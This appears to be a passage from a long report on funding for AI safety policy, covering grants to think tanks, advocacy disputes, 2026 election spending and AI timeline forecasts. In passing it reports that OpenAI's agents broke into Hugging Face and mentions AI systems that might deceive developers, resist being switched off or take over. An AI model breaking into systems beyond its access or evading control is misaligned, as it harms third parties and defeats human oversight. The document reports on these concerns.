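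| Olin to Harvard's law and economics center | $18 million | Eighteen years | Tied to the subject, with little control over its use |
| Scaife to Heritage | over $23 million by 1999 | Still giving after 46 years | Scaife attached no strings to most of his grants |
| The Kochs to George Mason | about $50 million by 2015 | Since about 1980 | Some agreements gave donors a role in choosing professors |
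| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $102 million | Five years, then two additions that extended it through 2025 | A launch grant, then general support |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | $32 million, plus $14 million for biosecurity | Repeated gifts from 2023 | At the discretion of RAND's president |
| Good Ventures to Horizon | $11.8 million in 2023 | Followed a fellowship that Open Philanthropy had run itself | General support |
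| Open Philanthropy to LawAI | $279,000 in early grants | Three small grants | One for general support, two for set projects |
| Open Philanthropy to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million in 2025 | Two years, after a grant in 2024 | General support |

Open Philanthropy restricted its grants no more than the conservative foundations did. Covington found that twelve conservative foundations gave 36 percent of their money as general support in the early 1990s. The share appears to be higher among these AI policy grants, although they are a handful of cases and not everything the funder gave. Its individual grants were also larger, and some ran longer than Olin's.

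It is too early to compare funders' patience over the whole life of a grantee. The oldest grant to CSET dates only from 2019, so nobody can yet know whether an AI funder will keep funding a think tank for twenty years.

The conservatives' favourite think tanks also had several donors who shared the cost, while most of these AI groups have had one dominant funder. Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit more donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, and that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate". But Forbes India put Moskovitz's own fortune at $11 billion and their foundation's assets at about $10 billion, so the $600 million they gave in fiscal 2025 was only about 3 percent of the total. Olin was spending at least 13 percent a year at its peak.

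### The expansion of 2026

Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its AI commitments since then. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they are a poor guide to its policy spending.

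Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million, is also for technical work. It went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The funder's other technical grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their developers, and $10 million for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other mathematicians to take up AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the institute's grant twelve days after the first conversation.

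Epoch AI's work is closer to policy, because it measures the progress of AI and publishes results that officials can use. It received $68 million for three years on the recommendation of Muehlhauser and a colleague, more than double what it had received in the previous four years. The funder had several years of Epoch AI's work to judge, whereas CSET got its largest grant before it had produced any work.

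In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, an open call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an idea and a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Launching an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
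| Expanding it, or starting large with an exceptional team | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed |

The starting grants are short compared with CSET's first five years, but founders whose work is going well can apply for the next stage after as little as three months, possibly before the first grant ends. This is close to Piereson's rule of giving people some money to see what they can do, though the first grant may be $2 million.

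Tailwind is mainly for technical work. Coefficient Giving's list of the people it most wants includes machine learning researchers, engineers of secure systems and auditors, but doesn't mention experience in government. Tailwind's aims are broader than research, though, and *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. Coefficient Giving hopes founders will build similar institutions for AI. An independent auditor of AI systems could matter a great deal to policy, because a law that requires audits can't work unless someone is able to do them.

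Olin did not publicize its growing budget because it wanted to limit the number of proposals, but Coefficient Giving advertises, sends out talent scouts and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders. It warns applicants that it may not be able to reply to everyone.

### Other funders' methods

Coefficient Giving also accepts unsolicited ideas about policy. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, was open to individuals and organisations anywhere and covered research and training, among other things. Coefficient Giving is the most important funder of this work, but some groups it does not fund can turn to other funders.

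The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits outside evaluators instead of relying on one program officer. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at each group as the group's funding grows. Suppose an evaluator rates the first dollar to group A at 10 and expects the value to fall steadily to 4 by the time A has $300,000, while the first dollar to group B is rated 6. If nobody else funds A, the evaluator's money goes to A until it has $200,000, when another dollar would do as much good at either group. The evaluators take turns giving in this way, so an evaluator who favors a group can fund it even if the others would reject it.

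Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the system is under strain. He has been an evaluator four times, and in the latest round the evaluators had over 200 applications to consider, even after an earlier filter. The fund expects about 30 hours of work from each evaluator, or about nine minutes per application, and he says he always spends more. A new platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same method but lets evaluators keep to subjects they know. It expects to give about $20 million in its first round and hopes to attract people with new money from AI company listings.

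Some smaller funders are quicker and less formal. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund lets individual grantmakers decide on their own, sometimes within days, and publishes everything. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. Both can fund someone for a year to find out whether an idea is worth a larger grant, though neither could support an institution like CSET.

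Humanity AI, a group of foundations that includes MacArthur, plans to spend $500 million over five years. It funds policy more than technical work, but focuses mainly on how AI affects democracy, work, education and culture. Its grants may strengthen some of the same institutions without doing much about catastrophic risk.

### The Center for AI Policy and the dispute over advocacy

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had asked Congress to license the most advanced AI systems and require independent audits of them. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. Two former staff members, including its executive director, blamed the closure partly on AI safety funders, who in their view favour research over advocacy.

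They argue first that Congress has little time for AI. The former director guesses that an average aide can give it 20 or 30 minutes a year. A research paper can't reach someone that busy unless an advocate brings it to the office and turns it into language for a bill. He thinks the field already has about a dozen good ideas that nobody is promoting, so more papers will add little. Yet by his count, American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. His former colleague thinks the ratio is closer to five to one, and estimates that advocacy gets less than 3 percent of all AI safety funding.

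Both figures come from people who wanted more money for advocacy, and they measure different things. A ratio of three researchers to one advocate would make advocates a quarter of the people in AI governance. The 3 percent is a share of all AI safety funding, most of which pays for technical research. The ratio also depends on who counts as a researcher. CSET publishes research, but briefing officials was one of its main goals from the start, and a Horizon fellow on a Senate committee may have more influence on a bill than an advocate who visits the office.

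Open Philanthropy also paid for some advocacy. It gave $3 million over two years in general support to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI issues as well as studying them. According to Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a summary of tax filings, a separate fund has supported an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The same fund gave almost $3 million in general support to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. So the funder did not object to advocacy in general, but it may have thought AI advocacy was riskier.

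Open Philanthropy's reasons for caution go back at least to 2019, when it launched CSET. It worried that heavy regulation of AI could come too early and do harm, and that even a careful think tank might encourage such regulation. Funders also worry that a clumsy advocate could make AI safety a partisan issue or lose the goodwill of an office that a better advocate might have persuaded, whereas a weak research paper usually does no worse than waste money. Legal limits on lobbying by charities are another reason for caution.

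Muehlhauser's history offers some support for this caution. Two of the fields he studied, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom), hardly grew. Their advocates sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure that this held the fields back, since both ideas may be infeasible. AI safety also has far more technical work behind it now than when he wrote.

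Funders also had particular doubts about the Center for AI Policy. People who know the funders told a former employee that the Center's own weaknesses explained most of its trouble. It had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction, and two founding members left early. The former employee came to give these failings more weight, and now thinks most funders set a very high bar for advocacy rather than opposing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, had backed the Center several times.

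The conservative funders' record partly supports each side. About half of Olin's grants went to university programs, so heavy spending on ideas is normal for this model. But the ideas that reached officials usually had someone promoting them, so a funder who pays for research without arranging for its promotion is copying only part of the model. Heritage spent a fifth of its budget on public and government affairs, the Manhattan Institute promoted *Losing Ground* to journalists, and the Kochs funded activist groups from the 1980s.

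The former director's second complaint is about how funders choose grantees. He reviewed the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions and found none who had made grants for a traditional foundation. He also found four with a background in academic-style research for every one with advocacy experience. He says the funders give applicants no written criteria, so he never learned what results his group was supposed to achieve. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants, where judges scored every application against published criteria, and he wants AI funders to do the same.

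Teles and Schmitt would probably disagree with scoring as a remedy. Scores have to be based on something countable, and the Center's 406 meetings would have earned it a good score, although its former employee concedes that nobody really knows what the meetings achieved. Coefficient Giving likewise tells Tailwind's founders that success, meaning an avoided catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. But the former director would let a grantmaker overrule the scores by writing down why, which would at least leave a record that someone could check later.

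His point about experience is stronger, but what AI grantmakers need is knowledge of the field they fund, more than time at an ordinary foundation. Olin hired Piereson because he knew universities, and most of Olin's best grants went to people and places he or his advisers understood. A grantmaker who knows research well may still misjudge a lobbyist. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to lead its AI policy work there. His Washington experience is in think tanks, so hiring him addresses the complaint about experience more than the one about advocacy.

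## Politics, opposition and dependence on AI wealth

Funders of advocacy have to decide which politicians their grantees should try to persuade. Olin and Scaife rarely had to think hard about this, because most of their grantees wanted smaller government and so did most Republicans, though the grantees disagreed about abortion, drugs and much else. When Republicans won an election, many grantees immediately got government jobs.

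AI safety has no party like that. It is a worry about one technology, which people can share whatever they think about taxes. In a 2025 Pew poll, cited in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*, about half of each party were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Only about a tenth were more excited than concerned. So AI safety funders can look for allies in both parties, but neither party depends on them. Voters also don't rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026).

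### Open Philanthropy and the right

Muehlhauser explained Open Philanthropy's position publicly in late 2024, shortly before Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk from AI was not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in AI policy, and most of the policymakers they knew, were left of centre, so he thought work with conservative audiences was especially urgent and neglected.

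Muehlhauser's main donor, Good Ventures, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, which limited what he could do. Muehlhauser called the boundaries fuzzy and said they might shift. Good Ventures still paid for programs that worked with Republicans, such as Horizon's fellowships, and Muehlhauser recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. He said those donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, but that after years of searching he had found only a few projects that seemed good enough.

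One critic replied that Good Ventures' limits helped to cause the shortage, estimating that about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, especially for AI policy, but agreed that the other donors declined most of his recommendations. Someone thinking of leaving a job to start a conservative AI institute would know that the largest funder might not support it and that the others usually said no. Few people would take that risk, so a funder could search for years and find little. By contrast, when Piereson visited Samuel Huntington at Harvard, he could offer him Olin's own money.

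Opponents already describe Coefficient Giving as partisan. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that a network centred on the funder has given out more than $611 million, and that 99.8 percent of the candidates it supported were Democrats. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of the claim deceptive. The total combines gifts to candidates, political groups and safety nonprofits, so the percentage for candidates does not measure the politics of the nonprofits. A Republican aide who sees only the headline may still decide not to meet the nonprofits.

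### Openly conservative and openly progressive institutes

Politicians tend to take advice from people who share the rest of their views, which is the best argument for openly partisan institutes. Anton Leicht gives examples in *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics. A candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about AI risk but would avoid any group with ties to AI companies. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. A conservative institute could present the risks as a matter of national security, and a progressive one as a matter of corporate power.

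The main argument against such institutes is that they could make AI safety a party issue. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the field would be in "a lot of trouble" if that happened. Each institute would have a reason to blame the other party for inaction, and its donors and allies would expect it to take sides on unrelated subjects. A funder would also have less control. Leicht concedes that good political operatives may come to share a funder's views on AI but will not let the funder choose their tactics.

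Even so, the Forum essay favours people on the left and right working openly for what they believe, and supporting each other without merging or pretending to share the same politics. This seems the better choice, because neutral institutes can't keep AI out of party politics by themselves. In 2026 many Democrats campaigned against technology companies, while some of the AI industry's largest donors gave mostly to Republicans. The Koch network's defeats on trade and immigration also suggest that funders should not rely on one party to keep sharing their views.

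### Election spending in 2026

AI safety funders can't count on business support the way the conservative donors often could. Muehlhauser wrote that groups he had directed money to regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose.

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main election group, began in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts in federal races. According to HR News, it is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which used a very large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules for AI.

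The table compares the two networks. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published after the election, while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The fundraising figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which is based on federal filings.

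| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Money raised before the election | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and its founders; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
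| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

On these figures, the safety side spent more than the industry side even though it raised less. But the $63 million is Public First's own count, and industry donors also gave in other ways. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. That total may include their gifts to Leading the Future.

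The win rates are weak evidence of either group's influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Public First took more risks, and its winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most sweeping state AI laws. But they ran in a very good year for Democrats, so it is hard to know how much the money helped.

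The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Leicht, who puts the spending for Bores at $19 million, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, was the favourite from the start. The victory also lost Leading the Future some support. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

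Both networks then spent much less on the general election. According to an Intercept analysis of federal filings cited by HR News, by late October the two had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

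Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the candidate's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But the industry can often get what it wants if Congress does nothing. AI safety groups need a bill to pass both houses and survive a possible veto, while their opponents can block it at any of those stages. The safety groups therefore had a much harder task, though the two sides spent similar amounts for most of the 2026 cycle.

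Public opinion may be a bigger obstacle for the industry than Public First is. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than industry spending, according to NDTV Profit. But much of this anger is about electricity bills, jobs and the power of rich companies rather than catastrophic risk, so it could help pass some AI law without helping pass the one safety funders want.

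It may also make a bipartisan law harder to pass. According to UA.News, several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, and the Democrats it supported did better. Some of its Republicans won, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing whether AI systems pose nuclear risks. But if AI safety's supporters in Congress are mostly Democrats, the issue will become partisan even if its funders didn't intend that.

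### Allies with an interest

Public First's largest known donor is an AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the safety side also received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this secrecy because AI safety groups ask companies to be open about their models so that outsiders can check them. One donor quoted in the article said the industry's super PAC had motivated the gift.

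Michael Horowitz's warning to the conservative law firms about depending on business could apply here too. Anthropic supports stricter rules than many of its rivals, but it may not support every rule an independent safety group would want. A law that burdened small developers more than large ones might suit it.

Defenders of Public First think staying out of elections would be worse. Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that nearly every poll shows the public wants more AI regulation, so a well-funded safety group starts with an advantage. Mike Levine, replying to a claim that AI safety groups had helped provoke the conflict, argues that the industry would attack them even if they sought no political influence. His example is the campaign against Bores, which accused him of being too close to the data company Palantir, though one of the campaign's own funders, Joe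 Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Levine has a point about the attackers' motives, but a group that spends $15 million on one candidate still gives them more to attack.

The institutes that conservative money built don't all take the industry's side. In work up to 2025, scholars at Cato and the Mercatus Center generally argued that companies should be free to release new technology without prior permission, and that existing law could deal with most harms. Heritage was more open to regulating technology companies, especially to protect children. A conservative AI safety institute would therefore have more in common with Heritage than with Cato and Mercatus, the two think tanks closest to the Kochs, although rules to protect children from chatbots are much narrower than a licensing system for advanced AI.

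### The $40 billion forecast

Most of the conservative foundations' money came from old fortunes in chemicals, oil and banking, whereas much of the new money for AI safety may come from the AI companies whose products concern safety funders.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects this wealth to produce roughly $40 billion a year in new giving. The number comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, a payments company (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in assets for philanthropy. If donors gave away 10 percent of that each year, they would spend $37 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

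The forecast depends on both companies going public and on donors giving quickly. If donors gave 5 percent a year, as most large foundations do, the total would be $18.5 billion. The forecast also covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare, so AI safety would get only part of the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

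Anthropic was the first of the two to list, on 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83, and they first traded at $111.50 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Five days later the price fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. KSL values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. By the same arithmetic, it was worth about $150 billion at the first trade and $102 billion at the low point five days later. That five-day drop is more than Berger's forecast for a full year of giving by all AI donors.

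Donors can't use most of this money yet. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, and the co-founders and other large holders up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, but many can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each sold a small part of their holdings, worth over $280 million, to the banks that ran the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

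### Funding that moves with AI shares

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of advanced AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research provides some of this scrutiny. It helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. If more such grants come from AI fortunes, a fall in AI shares could leave fewer people to check what the companies are doing.

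AI shares can fall without AI becoming less dangerous or needing less scrutiny. The Straits Times mentions two possible causes, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. Such competition could reduce Anthropic's value while putting powerful systems in more people's hands, so safety groups might lose money just as their work became harder.

The donors' wealth could also influence which policies they support. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said a slowdown in building data centres could reduce Anthropic's future revenue and therefore its value. A law that slowed construction would make many of these donors poorer. Some would support it anyway, but a group that depends on their money may hesitate to propose it.

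Coefficient Giving is less exposed to this problem. Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by KSL. The transfer removes a personal motive, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the money available for grants will rise and fall with their value. Olin's foundation also relied on the stock market, but it was not trying to restrain the companies whose shares it held.

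### Leicht's case for more policy groups

Leicht thinks AI safety will soon have more political money than it can use well. He wrote *The Flood* before the midterms, for AI company employees who were about to become rich. He argues that they will find only a few advocacy groups in Washington with experienced leaders and access to Congress, and that most of those groups share one strategy.

His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Obernolte had earlier called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path". The draft would turn the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Leading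 safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran ads against Trahan.

Leicht liked the draft and admits this affects his judgement, but he doesn't think the groups acted unreasonably. They expected a better deal later, and they had allies, such as child safety groups and unions, who would never have accepted the trade. He objects that no other well-funded safety group was there to support the bill. A politician who cares about AI risk but disagrees with the main groups may conclude that saying nothing is safer.

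He also thinks extra money for the same few groups will soon stop helping. The first dollars can pay for developing a message and persuading some politicians to care. Later spending mostly goes to expensive election contests, where opponents can respond for less. He would rather have many groups with different politics, including some that want to pause AI development and some that want strict rules only for the most advanced systems. If safety money went to every political camp, no camp would gain much by attacking it.

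Leicht himself raises the strongest reply. Democrats will probably write any serious technology law, and they can't win without unions, child safety groups and public opinion. On this view, one strong coalition has a better chance than a dozen small groups that confuse lawmakers by asking for different things. The midterms partly support this argument, since Democrats did well and Public First helped elect two politicians who wrote state AI laws. But the argument doesn't explain how a bill would get 60 votes in the Senate. Eth supports a strong Public First, but he thinks both sides have so much money that extra dollars will go to less useful things, which strengthens Leicht's case for putting some of the money elsewhere.

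Others doubt that donors lack places to give. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI donors don't need to build a new nonprofit sector, because 1.8 million American nonprofits already use roughly $600 billion in gifts each year. That is a good answer for a donor who wants to reduce poverty, but very few of those nonprofits can advise a senator on AI. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a Forum post, is more relevant because it names AI safety groups that could use more money. According to the post, the Center for AI Safety and its political arm were getting no money from Open Philanthropy at the time, and could use more than the $1.1 million and $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given them. These gaps are real, but grants of that size are tiny compared with the fortunes in Leicht's essay.

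Balsa Research, a small policy group outside AI, gives some idea of how fast such organisations can grow. It campaigns against the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. In a fundraising letter that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) published, Balsa says $650,000 would let it grow about as fast as is realistic over the next year. It had paid two teams of academics about $60,000 without meaningful results so far, while hiring one analyst in Washington produced results much faster than it expected. A larger group could use more money, but a donor with $50 million to give would need to fund dozens of groups Balsa's size.

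Leicht therefore wants existing foundations to look for founders and pay for new groups before the new donors can sell their shares. He also asks those donors to say now what they would fund later, so that founders can start work. A new group needs time to hire people already trusted in Washington, test its messages and earn a reputation. He thinks it must start very soon to be ready for the new Congress in 2027 and the presidential primaries that follow.

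## The years these methods need and the years AI forecasts allow

Few of the conservative foundations' grantees could have met the deadline that Leicht sets for new AI policy groups. The table gives the lag for the main cases, measured from the first grant to the first effect on law or policy that can plausibly be traced to it. Where the date of the first grant is unclear, the lag is measured from when the organisation opened or the book appeared. Two rows also show later results, because people who praise the model usually have those in mind.

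| Program | Start | Effect | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manne's economics course for judges | 1974, Olin's first grant | First judges attend in 1976 and decide differently soon afterwards | 2, plus a short time after the course |
| Center for Individual Rights | 1989 | Wins *Rosenberger* in the Supreme Court, 1995 | 6 |
| Heritage Foundation | 1973 | Supplies staff and proposals for Reagan's transition, 1980 | 7 |
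| Federalist Society, first jobs | 1982 | Reagan's administration and judges have hired the founders by 1989 | up to 7 |
| *Losing Ground* | 1984 | Congress replaces the main cash welfare program, 1996 | 12 |
| Pacific Legal Foundation | 1973 | Beats the California Coastal Commission in the Supreme Court, 1987 | 14 |
| Federalist Society, Supreme Court majority | 1982 | Republican appointees hold six of nine seats, 2020 | 38 |
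| More conservatives on law faculties | 1985, Olin's center at Harvard | No large gain by 2012 | over 27, if ever |

Only the judges' course has a causal study supporting its claimed effect, and Congress might have changed welfare without Murray's book. The table also makes patient funding look faster than it is, because it lists lags and so omits programs that never had an effect, such as the Capital Legal Foundation, one of Scaife's failures.

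The lag seems to have depended more on how much was already in place when the funding began than on the kind of organisation. Manne had decades of Chicago scholarship to draw on, while the Federalist Society had to wait for court vacancies.

The former director of the Center for AI Policy thinks that roughly a dozen good AI policy proposals already exist. If he is right, a funder can pay people to promote them now, much as Olin paid Manne. Leicht wants trusted institutes on the left and right, but most of these don't exist yet and will take longer.

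### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses several, and the earliest is an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier by August.

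The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. The milestone is reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

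The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week study by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Four fifths of a 90 percent speed-up is roughly 70 percent, which fits the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

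The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the figure is 1.4, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3 by the same arithmetic. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

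In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that such forecasts describe real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

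Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047.

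The forecast sounds earlier than it is because it assumes AGI will exist before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of its members would agree AGI existed before then. Half of that is 40 percent, so the panel's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 was probably below 50 percent.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, expected much earlier dates, with "weakly general AI" arriving in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second standard is harder to meet, partly because the system must also be able to control a robot.

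| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
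| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The forecasts with later dates all predate the METR report, and some of these forecasters may have changed their minds since. In a separate 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But doing AI research is a narrower achievement for an AI than beating good professionals in almost every desk job, so some of the gap between the dates would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence.

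Some people think the important decisions will come even sooner. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, an appeal from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez warns of a possible "point of no return in the next 12–18 months", when companies might have AI that is smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself thinks the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 are somewhat less than even. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

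### An illustrative calculation

A funder can calculate how much these disagreements matter. Suppose that each year, if transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving, and that the median wait is *m* years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is then one half after *m* years and one quarter after 2*m* years. A program that takes *L* years to produce results therefore has a probability of 2^(−L/m) of producing them before transformative AI arrives.

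A program with the same 12-year lag as *Losing Ground* has a 0.19 probability of taking effect in time if the median wait is 5 years. To match a fast program that is certain to succeed, it would have to be worth about 5.3 times as much when it does take effect in time. If the median wait is 24 years, roughly the time until 2050, the probability is 0.71 and the slow program needs to be worth only 1.4 times as much.

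The table extends the example to other lags, and to a median wait of 2 years.

| Lag | Median wait of 2 years | Median wait of 5 years | Median wait of 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 7 years | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 12 years | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
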